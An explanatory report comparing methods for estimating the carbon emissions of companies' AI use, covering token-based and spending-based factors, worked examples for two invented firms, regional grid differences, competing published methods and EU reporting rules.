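A coding agent resends its whole working session with each request. The agent's request has 70 times as many billed tokens as the chat message but only 12 times as many effective tokens, because the effective count gives each cached token a weight of 0.05. Nobody has measured the energy used to read a cached token, so this weight is a judgement between a lower limit based on providers' prices and an upper limit based on measurements of ordinary input.

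### The four terms

The factor starts from the benchmark average of 0.4285 J per output token, or 0.119 kWh per million, for a mid-sized model on Nvidia's H100. Llopis-Garcia multiplies this by 1.50 for the rest of the server, 1.10 for idle machines and a PUE of 1.20, which gives 0.236 kWh. At the world-average grid intensity of 483 g per kWh, that emits 0.114 kg per million effective tokens. The table converts the result to billed tokens, assuming 85% of them are input and none are cached.

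| Term | Calculation | kg of CO2e per million billed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Serving electricity | As above | 0.0344 |
| Making and transporting servers | 3,972 kg per eight-GPU server, over five years at 75% utilisation | 0.0010 |
| Building the data centre | 7.66 g per kWh the servers use | 0.0005 |
| Final training run | 2,040 tonnes over 695 trillion tokens | 0.0029 |
| Total | | 0.0388 |

The training term is calculated as in the Mistral example, but its two numbers come from different companies. Meta reported the 2,040 tonnes for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The 695 trillion tokens are a full-year extrapolation from OpenAI's statement that a new coding model had served more than 40 trillion tokens in three weeks. That model was growing unusually fast, so the token count is probably too large for most models, which would make the training term too small.

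The makers of closed models such as GPT and Claude do not publish the models' size or energy use. Llopis-Garcia therefore uses the provider's price tiers to class each model as small, mid or frontier, and assigns it the average emission factor of the open models measured in that class. The factors per million billed tokens are 0.012 kg for small models, 0.039 kg for mid models and 0.147 kg for frontier models. The mid-class factor varies by region, from 0.007 kg in Sweden to 0.040 kg in Singapore.

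### Why 0.039 kg is probably too low

Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 0.032 to 0.050 kg, but two choices of method affect the result more. For each model, Llopis-Garcia uses the most efficient test configuration that generates at least 20 tokens a second per user. Averaging all the configurations that meet that speed would raise the factor to 0.107 kg, 2.8 times as high. He also counts only final training runs. Including experiments and failed runs would give 0.057 to 0.114 kg. He reports that range on a separate line because it is based on companies' spending on computing, not their energy use.

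He describes 0.039 kg as the low end of this range, and published energy estimates support him. Those that could describe a mid-class model are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high as his, the lowest being Google's 0.24 Wh. For frontier models, his figure is closer to the published estimates, which range from 0.65 to 1.57 times his.

Mistral's 1.14 g per answer is much further away, at least 4.7 times his frontier-class figure for a similar answer on the world-average grid. He notes that Mistral's figure is for French electricity, which is about nine times cleaner. Using his emission factor for French electricity and excluding training, as Mistral does, would widen the gap to more than thirtyfold. Both figures include electricity and hardware, so differences in what they cover explain little of the gap.

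### Two invented companies

Llopis-Garcia applies the method to an invented European professional-services firm with 200 staff. In 2025 its software sent 90 million input tokens to OpenAI's GPT-4o and received 30 million output tokens, which makes 42.6 million effective tokens:

42.6 × 0.1187 + 120 × 0.0029 = 5.4 kg of CO2e

The 0.1187 kg covers electricity, hardware and construction per million effective tokens, and the 0.0029 kg covers training per million billed tokens. Users of the firm's 50 ChatGPT Enterprise seats sent 18,000 messages, which add 3.1 kg. The total is 8.5 kg a year, less than the 12 kg a year from the electricity used by the one laptop in the image-website example.

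The total would be 1.5 kg if the servers were in Sweden. It would be 26.1 kg if each model belonged one class higher, and 2.5 kg if each belonged one class lower. If 24% of conversations used reasoning, as OpenAI's chief executive reported for daily users on one paid plan in August 2025, the total would be 12.9 kg. All of these totals would be small in the accounts of a firm this size.

The other company has fifty developers who use coding agents. No real usage export is public, so Llopis-Garcia estimated their usage from Anthropic's statement that its coding tool costs businesses $150 to $250 per developer a month. At a mid-tier model's price, the middle of that range buys each developer 361 million tokens a month. The team uses 216 billion tokens a year, or 12.4 billion effective ones, and emits 2.1 tonnes with a mid-class model or 8.3 tonnes with a frontier one.

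The figure of 8.3 tonnes is based on the assumption that a frontier model costs no more per token. At the higher price, the same budget buys 40% fewer tokens, and the figure falls to about 5.0 tonnes. The 2.1 tonnes could also be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.0 tonnes, depending on the weights chosen for input and cached tokens within their ranges. Training makes up 30% of the total, compared with 8% in the standard factor, because the method assigns a cached token the same share of training emissions as any other token.

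Each developer accounts for about 42 kg a year, and each ChatGPT seat at the other firm for 0.06 kg. A company with limited time should therefore get exact token counts for its coding agents before turning to its chatbot. These developers are heavy users, though. One platform's average is about seventeen times lower, but that figure probably includes many dormant accounts.

Earlier estimates for companies were much larger. Desroches, Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the sustainable scaling of AI dilemma*, modelled a large company whose 100 uses of AI consumed 3.9 GWh and emitted 2,480 tonnes in a year. The company's size accounts for much of the difference, but their estimate for one chat with a 70-billion-parameter model, 1.55 Wh, is also about 16 times Llopis-Garcia's mid-class figure. They left out the training of the underlying models because they saw no fair way to divide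 it between companies and the general public.

### Estimating from the bill

When a company knows only what it paid, it can multiply its spending by the average emissions per euro of the supplier's industry. Economists calculate these averages from national accounts. Llopis-Garcia uses 0.1181 kg per euro for "computer and related services", from Austrian data for 2019, and adjusts the spending for inflation since then. The invented firm paid €465 for its 120 million GPT-4o tokens, so the result is:

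465 × 0.8140 × 0.1181 = 44.7 kg

The spending-based figure is 8.3 times the 5.4 kg calculated from the token counts. At list prices for one chat message, the ratio is 1.7 for the cheap GPT-4o mini on the world-average grid and 12.3 for GPT-4o in Virginia. The ratio rises with the price, a weakness shared by the cloud providers' price-based shares, and moving the work to a cleaner grid does not change the spending-based figure. The industry average also covers consultants and software developers, whose work has little in common with running accelerators.

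The token-based figure may be too low, so the ratio doesn't measure the error in the spending-based figure. If Llopis-Garcia had averaged the efficient and less efficient configurations, the token-based figure would have been about 15 kg instead of 5.4 kg, and the ratio would have been 3 instead of 8.3.

In *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap. For a company that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model, they estimate emissions of 13.4 tonnes based on spending, but 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes based on tokens. They warn that a spending-based estimate can also be too low, for instance if the provider sells below cost or runs on a dirtier grid.

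Emissions from software that includes AI in its price can still only be estimated from spending. The invented firm pays €8,000 a year for Notion, an office tool with AI features, and the emission factor gives 769 kg for the whole subscription. That is 90 times the total on the AI line, but Llopis-Garcia leaves it off that line because nobody can say how much of it comes from AI.

### Four other methods

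Bistline and most of his co-authors work for Watershed, which Trellis' *New suggested way to estimate AI emissions* describes as a carbon management firm. Two other methods were published in September 2026, one by the company Greenpixie and one, called CLEER, by the Sustainable AI Group. EcoLogits is an older open-source tool. Llopis-Garcia compared all of these with his own method. He founded a company that sells reporting software based on his method, and he says the three groups behind the 2026 methods compete with it. The table follows his comparison, with details from the groups' own publications where available.

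| Source | Llopis-Garcia | Bistline and colleagues | Greenpixie | CLEER | EcoLogits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for output tokens only |
| Idle machines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cooling and power losses | PUE of 1.20 | PUE of 1.10 | PUE by region | PUE of 1.45 | Yes |
| Hardware manufacture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-centre building | Yes | No separate figure | No | Yes | No |
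| Training | Final runs | On a separate line | Yes | All development | No |
| Lower rate for cached input | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

EcoLogits runs inside a program that calls a model. It records the model's name and the output tokens of each request, and estimates the size of closed models as a range. It suits a developer but not an accountant working from a quarterly bill. Since November 2025 it has used the same energy benchmark as Llopis-Garcia, but it assigns no energy to input, so its results are lower for work with long prompts.

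CLEER estimates the energy use of closed models from measurements of open ones, rather than from price tiers. The Sustainable AI Group measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs. For each closed model, it finds the five open models with the most similar published speed and delay, and infers the closed model's energy per token from theirs. Google's Gemini runs on Google's own chips, which outsiders cannot meter in this way, so the group bases its Gemini estimates on figures from Elsworth and colleagues.

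The results raise doubts about using price as a guide to energy use, because the cheaper model had the higher estimated use in about one in five comparisons between two models. Top-tier models used nearly four times as much energy as lightweight ones on average, whereas Llopis-Garcia's frontier class uses twelve times as much as his small class. A typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model.

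Sustainable AI Group publishes figures per session but not per token, so a company can't multiply its token counts by them. The group's *CLEER Dashboard* also assumes by default that the data centre burns gas on site at 640 g per kWh, while its accounting guide uses 410 g when the region is unknown. Someone who copies a number from the dashboard without changing this setting will get electricity emissions more than 50% higher than the guide's figure would give.

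### The same work under two methods

To compare the two methods fairly, Llopis-Garcia applied his own factors and those from Bistline and colleagues to his same two standard requests. He added Bistline and colleagues' separate training figure so that both sets of results include training. Both use the world-average grid intensity to calculate emissions.

| | Chat message | One request by a coding agent |
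|---|---|---|
| Bistline and colleagues | 0.62 Wh, 0.44 g | 30.2 Wh, 24.5 g |
| Llopis-Garcia, small class | 0.03 Wh, 0.02 g | 0.35 Wh, 0.23 g |
| Llopis-Garcia, mid class | 0.10 Wh, 0.05 g | 1.15 Wh, 0.83 g |
| Llopis-Garcia, frontier class | 0.37 Wh, 0.20 g | 4.28 Wh, 3.25 g |

The factor from Bistline and colleagues is 0.338 kg per million billed tokens, 8.7 times the mid-class factor of 0.039 kg. Energy accounts for 62% of the difference and training for 32%. Bistline and colleagues put training at 0.1 kg per million tokens, which is 34 times Llopis-Garcia's figure and higher than his estimate for all development.

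They calculated their energy factor backwards from Google's 0.24 Wh for a median prompt, assuming about 500 tokens per prompt and three times as much energy for an output token as for an input one. They then multiplied by a PUE of 1.10, which counts the overhead twice because Google's figure already includes cooling, but this adds only 10%. The 500-token assumption could cause a much larger error, because Google has never published the length of its median prompt. If that prompt had 1,210 tokens, like Llopis-Garcia's chat message, their energy factor would be less than half as high.

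Their factors are a poor choice for coding agents, mainly because they count 77,000 cached tokens as new text, which widens the energy gap with Llopis-Garcia's mid class from sixfold to 26-fold. Llopis-Garcia's mid-class factors are probably too low for chat. For a frontier chatbot, the two methods differ by less than a factor of two in energy, and either would do for a first estimate.

### The same request in Sweden and in Texas

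A buyer can sometimes choose where a model runs. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) compares the emissions from one request to the open model Kimi K3, with 5,000 input and 387 output tokens, on the same hardware in four places. The Swedish company sells AI computing in Sweden, so a large difference between locations is good for its business.

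| Location | Grid carbon intensity | Emissions per request |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8 g/kWh | 0.4 g |
| Ireland | 224 g/kWh | 1.6 g |
| Germany | 337 g/kWh | 2.5 g |
| Texas | 333 g/kWh | 3.2 g |

The request uses about 4 Wh in both Sweden and Texas, apparently not counting cooling. Making the hardware causes 89% of the request's emissions in Sweden, while electricity causes 90% of them in Texas. Even with carbon-free electricity, each request would therefore still cause about 0.34 g of emissions.

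Germany and Texas have almost the same grid intensity, so the extra 0.7 g in Texas must come mainly from cooling. According to *We open source our CO₂ emissions*, Berget AI models cooling from the local climate, with a PUE of about 1.15 in the Nordic countries and up to about 1.8 in hot places. A large modern data centre in Texas could do much better than 1.8, and if it matched the Nordic 1.15, the Texan figure would fall to about 2.2 g. The Swedish intensity of 8 g per kWh is also much lower than the 38 g that Llopis-Garcia uses, which includes emissions from building power stations and supplying fuel. With 38 g, the Swedish request would emit about 0.5 g. Both changes together would reduce the ratio of Texan to Swedish emissions from 8.5 to about 4.

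The direction of the effect is clear, because Llopis-Garcia's factors for frontier-class models, which exclude training, also differ by a factor of 6.7 between Sweden and Texas. But these figures use average grid intensities. Berget plans to add marginal estimates and warns that they may significantly change the Swedish results.

The choice of model can matter as much as the location. Answering a short question on Berget's Swedish servers emitted about 370 mg with Kimi K3 and 42 mg with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. Berget AI leaves out training because the published figures vary by 50% either way and it cannot verify them. Leaving out training makes a very large model's footprint look smaller than it would in a full cradle-to-gate calculation.

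### What European law requires

The European Union's sustainability reporting directive now applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. These companies must report their Scope 3 emissions for each significant category if climate change is material to their business. Under revised standards that apply from the 2027 financial year, they are to report emissions from purchased cloud computing and data-centre services as part of Category 1 where applicable. The current standards contain a similar rule for when these emissions are material.

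The rule for cloud services does not mention AI. Llopis-Garcia treats purchased AI as part of this subcategory, which is reasonable because a hosted model is a data-centre service. The law does not provide an emission factor or require a particular calculation method, so companies may use any of the methods above, including those based on spending.

From 2027, a supplier with up to 1,000 employees may refuse a larger customer's request for sustainability data beyond a fixed list, which contains no Scope 3 figures. The hypothetical 200-person firm could therefore decline to report its 8.5 kg of emissions.

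The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Customers have no right to see it. Llopis-Garcia thinks the duty mainly covers energy used for training and development, although the wording is ambiguous. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful models. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In April 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on how to measure the energy use of AI models, which could lead to an energy label.

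International standards are no further along. The International Telecommunication Union approved a method for assessing AI systems in February 2026, but it contains no emission factors and requires data that a customer doesn't have. The GHG Protocol is merging its corporate, Scope 2 and Scope 3 standards into one, with publication expected in late 2028. Its working group on Scope 3 is discussing AI, but has not published a draft on it.

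### The missing meter readings

Nobody has checked any of these token-based factors against the metered energy of a commercial AI service. Agreement between the methods is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share sources. Llopis-Garcia takes his 10% figure for idle machines from Google's study, Bistline and colleagues take their whole energy factor from it, and the Sustainable AI Group uses the few published provider figures to calibrate its estimates.

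Berget AI owns its servers and says it regularly compares the emissions it reports to customers with its metered consumption, but it has not said how large the difference is. A published comparison would be the first real test of a per-request method, though only for one small provider.

Llopis-Garcia has proposed running one open model on H100 servers while logging each request's tokens and each machine's power. This would test the largest term in his estimate, the accelerators' energy, but would not show how efficiently OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own models. To show that, a provider would have to publish the energy each model uses per million tokens, ideally with separate figures for input, cached input and output. Google already has the energy per prompt for each Gemini model, so it would only need to add the token counts.
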